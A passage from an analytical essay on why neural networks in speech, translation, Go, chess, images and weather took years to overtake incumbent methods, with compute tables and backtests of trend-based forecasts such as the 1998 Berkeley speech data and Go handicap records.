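| Speech, Microsoft, 2011 | 45.1 million weights × 111 million slices × 6 | 3 × 10¹⁶ per pass |
| Translation, Castaño and colleagues, 1997 | 80,360 weights × 3,000 pairs × 14 words × 1,000 to 3,000 passes × 6 | 2 to 6 × 10¹³ |
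| Translation, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 | 384 million weights × 12 million pairs × about 25 words × 7.5 passes × 6 | At most 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Go, Salk Institute, 1994 | 500 weights × 81 points × 3,000 games × about 70 turns × about 50 moves scored × 2 | About 10¹² |
| Go, AlphaGo's move predictor, 2015 | 3.9 million weights × 361 points × 5 billion positions × 6 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Images, AlexNet, 2012 | 700 million multiplications × 1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 6 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

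The full comparison puts each early result next to the one that won. A dash means there is no usable figure or nothing to report.

| Case | Training compute | Training data | Test | Margin to the best incumbent | Learned part | Techniques still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1998 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 142 hours | Public, broadcast news | 54% more errors | Scores for each slice of sound | Depth, thousands of context states, speaker adaptation |
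| Speech, 2011 to 2012 | 3 × 10¹⁶ per pass | 309 hours | Public, telephone calls | Level to one point ahead | Scores for each slice of sound | — |
| Translation, 1997 | 2 to 6 × 10¹³ | 3,000 sentence pairs | About 30 words, rigid sentences | Not measured | Whole translator | Gated memory, attention, word pieces |
| Translation, 2014 to 2016 | At most 5 × 10¹⁸ in 2014 | 12 million pairs in 2014 | Public contest | 2.2 BLEU behind, later 2.6 ahead | Whole translator | Word pieces and back-translation, until 2016 |
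| Backgammon, 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 300,000 games against itself | Full games against experts | Slightly ahead, by one expert's estimate | Evaluation, partly from hand-made features | — |
| Chess, 1995 | — | — | Shallow search against a free program | Won 13% of games | Evaluation, from hand-made features | Selective search, fast networks |
| Chess, 2017 | — | 44 million games against itself | Match with a leading program | 28 wins, 72 draws | Evaluation and choice of moves | — |
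| Go, 1994 | About 10¹² | 3,000 games against itself | Small board, weak opponents | Not measured | Evaluation | Tree search, move prediction, depth |
| Go, 2015 | 4 × 10¹⁹ for one network | 30 million human positions, 30 million games against itself | Matches with the leading programs | Won 494 of 495 | Evaluation and choice of moves | — |
| Images, 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 7,291 digits | Digits from real mail | Not measured on photographs | Whole classifier | Distorted training images, dropout |
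| Images, 2012 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 million photographs | Public contest | About ten points fewer errors | Whole classifier | — |
| Hidden Markov models, 1988 | — | 4,200 sentences | 997 words, new speakers | Unclear, but rival groups switched | Probabilities | — |
| Weather, 2020 | — | About forty years of records | Real global weather | Over twice the error | Whole forecast step | Height as a dimension, longer steps |
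| Weather, 2022 | — | About forty years of records | Real global weather | About a tenth less error | Whole forecast step | — |
| Genetic programming, 1994 to 2002 | Computers up to 13,900 times faster | None needed | Problems the researchers chose | Seldom measured | Whole design | Informed changes to programs |

How much of the system was learned does not separate the false starts from the crossovers. The translation networks of 1997 were a false start even though they learned the whole task, while speech recognition crossed over with the HMM still in place. Bourlard and Morgan kept the HMM because they knew of no principled way for a network alone to turn a sequence of sounds into a sequence of speech units. The encoder-decoder later did this kind of conversion for text, two years after speech recognition had crossed over without it.

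The realism of the test is a better guide to how long a learned method took to win. Methods for translation and small-board Go were tested unrealistically and took a long time to win, while those for backgammon and weather were tested realistically and won sooner. Speech had a realistic test and still a long wait, but by 1998 the test results plainly showed that the network was behind.

### Too little computing power

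Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, gain in the short run, and then lose to general methods that use growing computing power. He takes his examples from chess, Go, speech and vision, and thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use unlimited computation. Sutton also published the TD method behind TD-Gammon.

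The delays in translation, photographs and Go fit well with a shortage of computing power. Between the early result and the later one, training compute grew by a factor of about 100,000 in translation, 300,000 in images and 40 million in Go. No laboratory of the 1990s could have made up such differences by running its machines for longer. In speech the growth was far smaller, about a hundredfold even if the Microsoft network made twenty passes through its data. Yet the delays in all four fields were between 14 and 23 years. If the shortage of computing power had set the dates, speech should have crossed over long before Go. The Berkeley group's special processors gave it unusual computing power for the time, which partly explains the smaller growth in speech but also makes the group's defeat in 1998 harder to blame on slow machines.

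The absolute amount of training compute doesn't explain the outcomes any better. The 1998 speech network lost after using more than 300 times as much as TD-Gammon, which won. HMMs had taken over speech recognition on even slower computers. Sutton rightly cites their rise as an example of his lesson, but he places the victory in DARPA's competition of the 1970s, where the most successful system was Harpy, which used handwritten knowledge. His lesson also does little to explain why Gaussian mixtures held off neural networks in the 1990s, since Gaussian mixtures were also a general statistical method that improved with more data and computing.

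Genetic programming is a more direct counterexample. It is a form of search, it used little human knowledge, and its results improved as computers did, but it did not win. Defenders of the lesson can answer that it used computation poorly, which is probably right. But then a forecaster needs to know in advance which general methods use computation well, and the lesson identifies only two very broad families.

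### Too little data

A lack of data best explains why neural networks took so long to succeed with photographs. They had read digits well since 1989, but nobody had a million labelled photographs until ImageNet. Weather forecasting supports the same explanation, since forty years of global records were ready when the first global networks appeared in 2018, and the crossover took only four or five years.

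A shortage of data does not explain the false start in speech recognition, because deep networks beat Gaussian mixtures with 24 or 50 hours of recordings, less than the Berkeley group had. English-French translation already had more than 1.7 million sentence pairs in the 1990s, and Go had about half a million recorded games by 2001. In games, computing power can mostly make up for a shortage of data. DeepMind had enough processors to generate the 30 million games that AlphaGo's value network needed.

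### Missing techniques

Weather forecasting gives the clearest evidence that technique mattered. Pangu-Weather used the same records on the same grid as FourCastNet, and its five-day forecast error was more than a third lower, though it may also have used more computing. In translation, adding attention to a network raised its score by nine BLEU points. Chess programs needed either a network that could guide the search or one that the program could update with little computation after each move, and neither existed in 1995.

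Some of the missing techniques already existed, but nobody in the field was using them. Gated memory was available from 1997, but translation researchers ignored it for more than fifteen years. Thirteen years passed before Coulom built on Brügmann's random playouts for Go. Allen trained a network with three hidden layers on his toy sentences in 1987, eleven years before the Berkeley speech group put all its computing power into a single layer. In 2009 people thought pre-training was the missing technique in speech, but it turned out to be almost unnecessary.

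So this explanation is strong for translation, chess and Go but weak for speech and handwritten digits, where the helpful changes were already known or easy to try.

### An incumbent that was still improving

A challenger has to improve faster than the method it is chasing. In the broadcast news tests, the lowest error rate fell by about a sixth between 1997 and 1998, although the recordings differed from year to year. The Berkeley group expanded its network from 2,000 hidden units to 8,000 and its training data from 37 hours of speech to 142. This required about fifteen times as many weight updates per pass and reduced the combined system's errors by 12 per cent. The challenger therefore gained less from a fifteenfold increase in computation than the incumbent gained in a year, and hardware was not improving fast enough to allow another increase of that size every year.

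Go fits too. While neural networks were getting little attention, tree search improved Go programs by nine ranks and so raised the standard a network had to meet. In backgammon, TD-Gammon's strongest opponent was BKG, a program from the 1970s, and it needed to beat BKG only once.

Other incumbents had almost stopped improving when they lost. The best ImageNet systems with hand-designed features had error rates of 25.8 per cent in 2011 and 26.2 in 2012. Edinburgh's syntax-based translator gained a tenth of a BLEU point in its last year in the lead. But stagnation did not always lead to a neural network taking over. Hand-written Go programs had become steadily harder to improve by the 1990s, but tree search overtook them, not a network. Chess is the clearest counterexample to this explanation, because Stockfish was still getting stronger in 2020, when its developers adopted a network.

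### Why a better idea can raise the error rate

Researchers' habits can also protect an incumbent method. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that developers had tuned the leading recognizers for so long that almost any sufficiently new approach would raise their error rates. A field that rewards only lower error rates would therefore suppress the ideas it needed. In one of his examples, the error rate reached 130 per cent before eventually improving. Rates above 100 per cent are possible because inserted words count as errors.

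Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restate the argument with a function, error = F(P), where P is all the adjustable choices in a system. If F had a single valley, developers could reach its lowest point by always choosing a change that reduced the error. With several valleys, this procedure leads to the bottom of the nearest one. A new system in a deeper valley may start with a higher error than the old system. Nobody publishes that first result, so the new system isn't developed further.

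Bourlard and Morgan had seen the effect in their first hybrid, which inserted spurious words until they reset the probability of leaving a word. The earlier value had suited the old scores. A developer who tried the network without that adjustment would have blamed it for the errors.

In May 1996 Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan published a 27-page version in the journal *Speech Communication*, and the same issue carried ten replies. According to dblp's *Speech Communication, Volume 18*, they came from Atal, de Mori, Flanagan, Furui, Haton, Hunt, Jelinek, Lippmann and Seneff, and jointly from Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel. Several had built incumbent systems, including Jelinek, who had led IBM's group. A year after his reply, "Recognition by humans and machines: miles to go before we sleep", Lippmann (1997) reported in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* that machines often made more than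 ten times as many errors as people, even on clearly recorded read speech. The incumbent was therefore far from the lowest possible error rate, as it had to be for the argument to matter.

It is harder to establish whether the leading systems were really stuck in a poor local minimum, and advocates of every failed method could have made the same claim. Hermansky and Morgan admit that much of the 1996 paper promoted approaches its three authors were then proposing. They also report that, as reviewers and editors, they rarely saw papers with negative results, and they suspected researchers of censoring themselves. Without those papers, nobody can compare the number of methods that raised the error rate and later succeeded with the many that raised it because they were bad.

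Later history supports a narrower version of this claim. The methods that lowered the error rate at once, such as the tandem recognizers of 2000 and the Microsoft network of 2011, left most of the tuned system alone. The Berkeley group's new sound measurements of 1998, which Morgan, Ellis and colleagues describe in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, also worked as an addition to existing models. Some complete replacements did worse at first. Neural translators trailed the best statistical systems in 2014, and the weather networks of 2020 had over twice the physical model's error. But both caught up within about two years, so a temporary rise in errors explains only a short delay. AlexNet also replaced the whole system, but its errors on the contest's test never rose above those of earlier methods.

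### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Deep networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. An ordinary processor executes almost any sequence of instructions well, but data must pass through a single channel between it and the memory. That channel becomes the bottleneck for neural networks, which spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, repeating the same simple operation on many numbers. Graphics processors do many of these operations at once. Companies developed them for games and film, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s.

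Her essay allows a rough estimate of how much time this accident saved. She says microprocessor performance grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2010, or doubled every three years. Cireşan's group found that a graphics card trained its digit networks about 40 times faster than a standard processor. Doubling every three years, ordinary processors would have needed another sixteen years to become 40 times faster, about as long as most of the delays in the table.

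Software also favoured the incumbents. Hooker points out that into the 1990s, artificial intelligence students learned LISP and Prolog, languages designed for logic, while neural network researchers mostly had to write their own low-level code. Convenient packages for neural networks appeared only in the 2000s.

The hardware explanation fits photographs and translation best. It is less convincing for speech, since the Berkeley group had built processors for neural networks and still finished seventh. Hooker says other special machines were short-lived because, without a consumer market, each new version cost too much. Cheap graphics cards let hundreds of groups try hundreds of designs, whereas the right chip in a single laboratory could train one large network. She also concedes that it is hard to determine whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The sixteen-year figure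 has the same limitation, because it measures speed on one task, not when researchers would have thought to use that speed.

### Whether compute and technique can be separated

Most of these explanations assume that compute and technique contribute separately, which is sometimes true on small tasks. In Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit reader, modern methods alone cut the errors from 82 to 32, and extra data alone cut them from 82 to 54. If the two effects were independent, combining them would leave about 21 errors (82 × 32/82 × 54/82). He got 24, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few errors.

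In language modeling experiments, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained both kinds of model at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and measured how much more computation an LSTM needed to reach the same loss. It needed 7.9 times as much at a low standard of performance and 29 times as much at a higher one. From fitted curves, they estimated that the factor was about 77 for the computing budgets of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023. Most other changes they tested, such as the choice of optimizer, seemed to help by about the same factor at every size.

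A growing advantage follows whenever two methods have learning curves of different steepness. Suppose that, above a floor that neither can get below, the old method's loss falls with compute *C* as *C*^(−α) and the new method's as *C*^(−β), with β larger than α. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed for a given loss is then

advantage = *k* × *C*^(1 − α/β)

where *C* is what the old method uses and *k* is a constant. With invented values of α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the exponent is 0.2, so each hundred-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by ten. If the two methods break even at 10¹⁸ operations, then at 10¹³, about the scale of TD-Gammon, the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one. A careful trial in 1992 would have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, warning that some algorithms might do worse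 in small trials and better in large ones.

Their evidence comes from small networks, and the largest factors are extrapolations that depend heavily on the exact slopes. They also admit that better settings might narrow the LSTM's deficit. This has some precedent in translation, where Sennrich and Zhang cut the amount of text a neural translator needed by a factor of about 150, mainly by changing its settings.

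*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but explains it differently. Developers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were expanding their computing and looking for ways to use it. By the same reasoning, researchers in the 1990s would have looked for methods that worked well on a workstation. Support vector machines and speaker adaptation for Gaussian mixtures were excellent methods of that kind.

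Scale-dependent gains could therefore explain why nobody discovered the advantages of some designs earlier, but they do not explain every delay. A second hidden layer helps even a small speech recognizer, and convolution helps most when examples are scarce, as the Salk network showed with fewer than 500 weights. Small trials in the 1990s could have detected both benefits, and they did detect the benefit of convolution.

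### Signs an observer could have read

An observer in the 1990s had no way of running the later experiments, but could read published scores and watch what other researchers did. Each of the obvious signs was right in some cases and wrong in others:

| Sign | Where it pointed the right way | Where it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Near parity on a public test | Translation in 2014 | Speech in 1995, when scarce training data favoured the network |
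| A large deficit on a public test | Speech in 1998, for the following decade | Weather in 2020, when the deficit had two years left |
| Success on a neighbouring task | From Go to chess in 2017 | From backgammon to chess, and from cheques to photographs |
| Results that improve with computing | Weather | Genetic programming, which never crossed over |
| Diminishing returns | Hand-designed image features by 2012 | Speech in 1999, when they applied to a single hidden layer |
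| Gains from adding the challenger to the incumbent | Neural language models in translation | Segment models in speech, which never won |
| Researchers changing methods | Toward HMMs in the 1980s | Away from neural networks in the late 1990s |

Adding a network to an incumbent system lowered its errors from the early 1990s in speech and from 2006 in translation. This was fair evidence that the network had learned something the incumbent lacked, but it was almost no help in predicting when the crossover would come. It came about twenty years later in speech and about ten years later in translation.

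Comparing how fast both methods were improving on the same test was a better guide. In weather and translation, the networks were catching up quickly shortly before they took the lead. In speech in 1998, the comparison favoured the incumbent, which stayed ahead for another decade. But the sign appears only a year or two before the crossover, and only if somebody tries the challenger on the incumbent's test, which nobody did for neural translation in 1997. Nobody could have predicted AlexNet from the winning ImageNet scores of 2010 and 2011 either, because both came from systems with hand-designed features.

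## What trend forecasts made at the time would have said

When two methods are improving on the same test, a forecaster can extend both trend lines to predict when they will cross. To backtest this approach, the forecaster makes the prediction using only the data available at a past date, then compares it with what happened.

### Rules for a fair backtest

Backtests can easily look too accurate, because the person fitting the trend already knows the outcome. To limit this bias, the forecast must use only figures that existed at the chosen date, and the results for both methods must come from the same test. The forecast must also give a range of dates that covers the reasonable assumptions, because a single date doesn't show how much those assumptions matter.

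*Speech Recognition at ICSI* (Ellis, 1998), a set of slides from September 1998, put the lowest error rates on broadcast news at 27 per cent in 1996 and 16 per cent in 1997, both from the Gaussian-mixture system HTK. Part of this 41 per cent fall came from the 1997 recordings being easier. On the 1996 recordings, the newer system had an error rate of 22 per cent, 19 per cent lower than the 1996 system's.

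The forecast also depends on whether error is plotted against time or training compute. According to the same slides, the Berkeley group's own error rate fell from about 50 per cent in April 1998 to about 26 per cent by September. If that trend had continued over time, the group would have passed the best system in the world early in 1999. But the drop mostly came from assembling a new system from known parts, and gains of that kind soon end. Plotting error against training compute gives a slower and more believable forecast.

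No rule removes the hindsight bias in choosing the case. The Berkeley figures are worth extending today because neural networks won, but a forecaster in 1998 would have had no particular reason to pick those figures over the results of other challengers.

### The Bell Labs method

Forecasters in the 1990s already had a published way to extend a learning curve. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) wanted to know which of several digit readers was worth a long training run. Training them all on a small sample and keeping the best can pick the wrong one, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the reader that does best with 10,000 examples is no longer the best with more than 15,000.

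Their method uses the error on the training examples as well as the error on new ones. With few examples, a network fits its own examples too closely, so the training error is too low and the test error too high. As the number of examples *l* grows, both approach the same floor *a*:

test error = *a* + *b*/*l*^*α*

training error = *a* − *b*/*l*^*α*

The sum of the two is 2*a*, a constant. Their difference is 2*b*/*l*^*α*, which is a straight line with slope −*α* on log-log axes. A few short training runs are therefore enough to estimate the floor, the amplitude *b* and the exponent *α*.

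Suppose a network has a test error of 5 per cent and a training error of 1 per cent after 2,500 examples, and 4 and 2 per cent after 10,000. The two errors add up to 6 both times, so the floor is 3 per cent. The difference between them halved, from 4 to 2, when the number of examples quadrupled, so *α* is 1/2. With 40,000 examples the difference should be 1, which puts the test error at 3.5 per cent. Someone who looked only at the test errors might have expected them to fall by another full point, to 3 per cent.

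Cortes and colleagues first checked the method on a simple classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They fitted the lines to runs with at most 2,560 examples and predicted the errors up to 15,360 very well. They then used the method to decide whether to train a new network, an early LeNet with added feature maps, on all 60,000 of their digits, which would take three weeks. From three shorter runs, with up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that the new network's error on the full set would be less than half the old one's. They did the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

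This extrapolation succeeded under favourable conditions. The prediction went only five times beyond the largest short run, and the network, the type of data and the test all stayed the same. It also covered only three more weeks, so nobody had to guess how rivals or computer prices would change.

### Speech from November 1998

The Berkeley speech experiment provides the best data for backtesting a false start. Doubling both the size of the hidden layer and the amount of training speech cut the network's word error rate from 38.6 to 35.3 per cent, and doubling both again cut it to 31.6 per cent. Each step quadrupled the training compute. Over the two steps, the error rate fell to 31.6/38.6 = 0.819 of its starting value. The square root of 0.819 is 0.905, so each fourfold increase in compute removed about 9.5 per cent of the errors on average.

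On the first official test set, SPRACH had an error rate of 21.7 per cent and LIMSI 13.8. If the whole of SPRACH improved at the same rate as its largest network, the number of fourfold steps *n* needed to catch up follows from

21.7 × 0.905^*n* = 13.8, so *n* = log(13.8/21.7) / log 0.905 ≈ 4.5

That is about 530 times the compute (roughly 4^4.5), or about nine doublings. Gordon Moore's rule of thumb for computer chips was commonly quoted as a doubling every 18 months or every two years. If the incumbent did not improve, the learned method would catch up in 2012 at the faster rate and in about 2017 at the slower one.

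The 2012 answer matches the crossover exactly, but other equally reasonable readings of the 1998 data give later dates:

| Figures used | Errors removed per fourfold compute (%) | Compute needed | Date, doubling every 18 months | Date, doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, 38.6 to 31.6 | 9.5 | 530 times | 2012 | 2017 |
| Ellis's September slides, 40 to 33 | 9.2 | 680 times | 2013 | 2018 |
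| Network alone, allowing for better labels | 7.6 | 2,700 times | 2016 | 2022 |
| Combined with the recurrent networks, 30.4 to 26.8 | 6.1 | 21,000 times | 2020 | 2028 |

The September figures come from two networks, one with 200,000 parameters trained on 4 million slices of speech and the other with four times as many of each, which makes two fourfold steps. For the third row, I assume that each of the two extra rounds of relabelling before the last run reduced errors as much as the one round that the team measured separately, which cut the error rate from 39.4 to 38.6 per cent. The combined figures in the last row are arguably the most relevant, because SPRACH was a combined system. Using the second set of official recordings, or both sets together, changes the first row by less than a year.

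All these dates assume that the curve keeps its slope. Ellis and Morgan reported diminishing returns for their largest systems, so a forecaster could have fitted a curve with a floor, as the Bell Labs group did. With the allowance for labels, the error falls from 38.6 to 35.3 to about 32.9 per cent, so the second step cuts it by roughly 0.72 times as much as the first. If every later step shrinks in the same proportion, the network's error can fall by at most another 19 per cent. SPRACH would then level off at about 17.6 per cent and never reach 13.8, however fast computers became.

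### An incumbent that does not stand still

The least realistic assumption was that the incumbent would not improve. Woodland, Hain and colleagues report in *The 1998 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System* that a year of changes cut HTK's errors on the 1997 test recordings by 13 per cent. The network's trend line for errors falls by only 3.3 per cent a year, assuming compute doubles every 18 months. If the incumbent kept improving at HTK's rate, the gap would grow every year and the lines would never meet.

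Even slow progress by the incumbent has a large effect, because the date depends on the difference between two small rates:

years to crossover = log(21.7/13.8) / (*r*ₙ − *r*ᵢ)

The logarithm is natural, and *r*ₙ and *r*ᵢ are the yearly rates at which the logarithms of the network's and the incumbent's errors fall. If the incumbent's errors fall by 1 per cent a year, the date moves from 2012 to 2018. At 2 per cent it moves to 2033, and above 3.3 per cent there is no date. To get the date right, a forecaster would have had to know the incumbent's future progress to within a fraction of a percentage point a year.

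HTK's gain in 1998 was also hard to project because it came from many sources. With the system adapted to each speaker, doubling the training speech from about 70 to 140 hours lowered the error rate by only about half a point, out of a total gain of about two. Newer text and better methods for the language model contributed about 0.9 points. Much of the rest came from compensating for the length of each speaker's vocal tract and from a further stage of adaptation. Other promising ideas didn't improve the complete recognizer, including a way of sharing Gaussian curves between states that removed a full point of error from a simple one.

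If the best error rate had kept falling by 13 per cent a year, it would have reached about 2 per cent by 2012. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019) reports error rates of 6.5 and 5.9 per cent for a neural system on two other sets of broadcast recordings. If we ignore the difference in recordings, the error rate fell by an average of about 4 per cent a year from 1998. The forecast of "never" relied on the incumbent improving at a rate that could not last, and the forecast of 2012 relied on it ceasing to improve at once.

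### Why the match with 2012 was luck

Two steps are too few to establish a slope, and part of the slope comes from better labels. The lines are also for broadcast news, while the evidence for a crossover in 2012 came mostly from telephone calls and voice search. On broadcast news, the deep network in the 2012 review made only 7 per cent fewer errors than the Gaussian mixtures.

The extrapolation also describes a network that nobody built. Splitting a 530-fold increase evenly between size and data multiplies each by 23, which gives a single hidden layer of about 184,000 units, nearly 60 million parameters and about 3,300 hours of transcribed speech. Microsoft's 2011 network had a similar number of parameters, but in seven layers, and needed about a tenth as much speech and far less computation. The Microsoft team got poor results with one very wide layer, which suggests that the extrapolated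 network would have fallen short.

The assumption about hardware was wrong too. At Hooker's figure of three years per doubling for ordinary microprocessors, nine doublings would have taken until 2026. Graphics cards made up much of the difference and deeper networks reduced the compute needed, but a forecaster extending the trend in 1998 would not have accounted for either.

### Go from 1998, 2006 and 2013

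Go has a longer record, thanks to handicap matches against people. Nick Wedd's website, computer-go.info, lists them from 1986. The best early series comes from the Ing Foundation in Taiwan, which offered prizes to programs that could win two games out of three against strong young players at progressively smaller handicaps. Programs won the prizes at 17 stones in 1991, at 15 and 13 in 1995 and at 11 in 1997. Programs tried for the nine-stone prize in 1998, 1999 and 2000, but none ever won it.

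*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, puts different opponents on one scale by counting an *n*-stone handicap as *n* − ½ ranks. It treats the Taiwanese trainees as amateur 6 dan and a top professional as equivalent to amateur 9 dan. A program that beats a 6-dan player with 11 stones is therefore 10½ ranks weaker than that player, or about 6 kyu, and 13½ ranks weaker than a top professional.

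A forecaster in 1998 would have seen Go programs gain six stones between 1991 and 1997, or one a year, and predicted a win over a top professional in 2011. Counting the failure at nine stones in November 1998 as another year without progress moves the prediction to 2014. Both dates are close to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and far more accurate than the 1997 newspaper forecast Wei quotes in *Notch one more for computers*, that it might take a hundred years or more.

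But the opponents varied. In 1995 they were a nine-year-old and two ten-year-old youth champions, and players who had met a program before could do far better against it. In July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had studied HandTalk's weaknesses, gave it 17 stones and won. A month later Martin Müller, a 5-dan, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won. Converting such large handicaps into ranks is doubtful, but at one stone a year the first result puts the date at 2028 and the second at 2031.

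By mid-2006 the favourable trend had flattened, as no program had clearly improved on the 1997 result. Progress since 1991 had averaged about 0.4 stones a year, which would reach the target around 2039, but at the rate since 1997 programs would never reach it. Faster hardware seemed unlikely to help, since extra processor power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info.

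Tree search outpaced this trend almost at once. In August 2008 MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap, which put it nearly five ranks above the 1997 record. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with a handicap of five stones and then four. More hardware cannot explain the progress between the two matches, because MoGo ran on 3,200 processor cores and Zen on 22.

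Grace (2013) collected several such series in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She found that programs improved by a bit under one stone a year in the Ing matches, and that Zen improved by close to one dan a year on the Go server KGS. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives a slightly faster rate for Zen, from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. Extrapolating Zen's rank puts it at 9 dan in 2015 or 2016, and extrapolating the professional handicap matches gives a date between 2014 and 2017.

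| Forecast made in | Record extended | Stones or ranks per year | Implied win over a top professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1998 | Ing matches from 1991 | 0.9 to 1 | 2011 to 2014 |
| Late 1998 | Wins by players giving very large handicaps | 1 (assumed) | 2028 to 2031 |
| Mid-2006 | All results since 1991 | 0.4 | About 2039 |
| Mid-2006 | Results since 1997 | 0 | Never |
| Late 2013 | Handicaps from professionals since 2008 | 1 to 1.5 | 2014 to 2017 |
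| September 2015 | Handicaps from professionals since 2008 | 0.75 | 2020 |

The forecasts did not improve steadily as the event came closer. The 2006 forecast was much worse than the more favourable one from 1998, and the September 2015 forecast, made a month before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, was worse than those from 2013. Since 2012, programs had still needed a four-stone handicap to beat top professionals, and in March 2015 Crazy Stone lost to Chikun Cho with a three-stone handicap.

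At least one person made such a forecast. Brundage reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and expected superhuman Go within four years, which was one year off. Rémi Coulom, who knew the programs far better than most, thought in the years just before AlphaGo that it would take another decade. Brundage takes this as support for extrapolation over expert intuition, but concedes that Yamashita would probably have moved the date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015, because progress had slowed.

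AlphaGo then surpassed the previous record by at least three and a half ranks within about a year. Other programs had already begun to make some of this jump. Brundage notes that an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached about 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. But a week after AlphaGo's match with Lee, Zen still needed a three-stone handicap to beat the professional Koichi Kobayashi, and Facebook's program DarkForest lost to him with the same handicap.

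The Go series is also limited as evidence about learned methods because it tracks the best program of each year, whatever its method. The 1998 forecaster who predicted 2014 was nearly right about the date but had no information about neural networks, because the Salk network of 1994 had never played a rated game on the full board. The forecast would have been just as accurate if hand-written programs had kept improving and won.

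### Translation before 2013

Neural translation had no comparable trend to extend. Allen's 1987 network and the Spanish network of 1997 both had vocabularies of about 30 words, so vocabulary size was flat over ten years. Accuracy had almost no room left to improve on the 1997 network's own task. Extrapolating from either measure would not have predicted the translation of newspaper text.

Annual contests provided a usable series of scores for statistical translation. Edinburgh's best statistical English-German system scored 20.3 BLEU in 2013, 20.9 in 2014 and 22.0 in 2015. Extending that trend gives 22.9 for 2016, reasonably close to the actual 22.1. But neural translation had only one score on that test by the end of 2015, 18.9, so there was no trend to extend. Its next score, 24.7, already beat the statistical system. Neural language models inside statistical systems had a longer record,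 but it measured how much they improved those systems, not how well a network could translate by itself.

To calculate a date from computing power instead, someone in 1997 would have had to know the size of the network that eventually worked, which nobody did. Even with that knowledge, the forecast would have been too late. The 2014 system used between 20,000 and 140,000 times the training compute of the Spanish network, or 14 to 17 doublings. At 18 months each, these would have taken until sometime between 2018 and 2023. The network arrived in 2014 because its developers also spent far more on a single training run than anyone had spent on neural translation in 1997, a decision that could not have been predicted from chip prices.

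### From backgammon to other games

TD-Gammon had a good trend within backgammon. A straight line through its points per game against leading players reaches parity in about 1995.

The same line doesn't apply to chess, because its vertical axis is points won at backgammon and its slope reflects how much a network can learn about backgammon from more games, features and search. To get the curve for chess, a forecaster has to find its floor, amplitude and exponent by training on chess. These can differ a lot even between closely related tasks. When Cortes and colleagues tested three versions of a classification problem, the harder versions had higher floors and smaller exponents, so they were also slower to learn.

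One early score in the new game is not enough either. Suppose a network has an error rate of 20 per cent on each of two tasks after 1,000 examples. On the first task, the error falls towards zero with an exponent of 0.9. On the second, it falls towards a floor of 10 per cent with an exponent of 0.7. After 100,000 examples, the error is 0.3 per cent on the first task and 10.4 per cent on the second.

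Chess did provide a trend in the 1990s, but it was misleading. KnightCap gained 500 rating points in its first three days of learning, mostly by giving sensible values to features whose weights had started at zero. That could happen only once, but a straight-line forecast would have had KnightCap reaching 2800, about the level of the world champion, in another four days. The leading programs gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, by the ratings that Grace collected. A learned evaluation function had to keep gaining faster than that for years, and three days of data could not show whether it would.

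### What a learning curve can predict

A learning curve works best for predicting how well a given design will do on the same test with several times as much data, which is the question Cortes and colleagues asked. Even an approximate answer can show that a larger run is worthwhile, or that a design that looks worse today will overtake a rival.

Brundage used a similar curve in public the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. DeepMind had measured the program's rating with different amounts of hardware at two seconds a move. He extrapolated to the equivalent of roughly five minutes a move and found that extra computation alone might bring AlphaGo to about 3,500 points, near Lee's level. AlphaGo won the match, but this was weak evidence for his extrapolation because DeepMind had also improved the program since October. His assumption of constant returns was also optimistic. In the Go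 programs that Grace examined, each doubling of computation added about 100 rating points, but the gain shrank as the doublings continued.

A curve fitted to one design cannot predict the effect of changing the design. The Berkeley measurements covered networks with one hidden layer of different widths, so they could not show how much a second layer would help. Similarly, the Go record up to the middle of 2006 contained no sign of tree search. A forecaster can allow for such changes by studying how often they occurred in the past, but that is a separate estimate and much more uncertain than the fit of the curve.

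To convert a compute estimate into a calendar date, forecasters must also predict how much somebody will decide to spend. Brundage makes this point about Go. The trend before AlphaGo came mostly from programs written by one or two people and run on modest machines, whereas DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project and used 280 graphics processors for the largest version it tested. He argues that forecasters should have expected a jump above the trend if a large company made a serious attempt. That conditional forecast is sound, but forecasters could not have predicted from past matches when a company would try.
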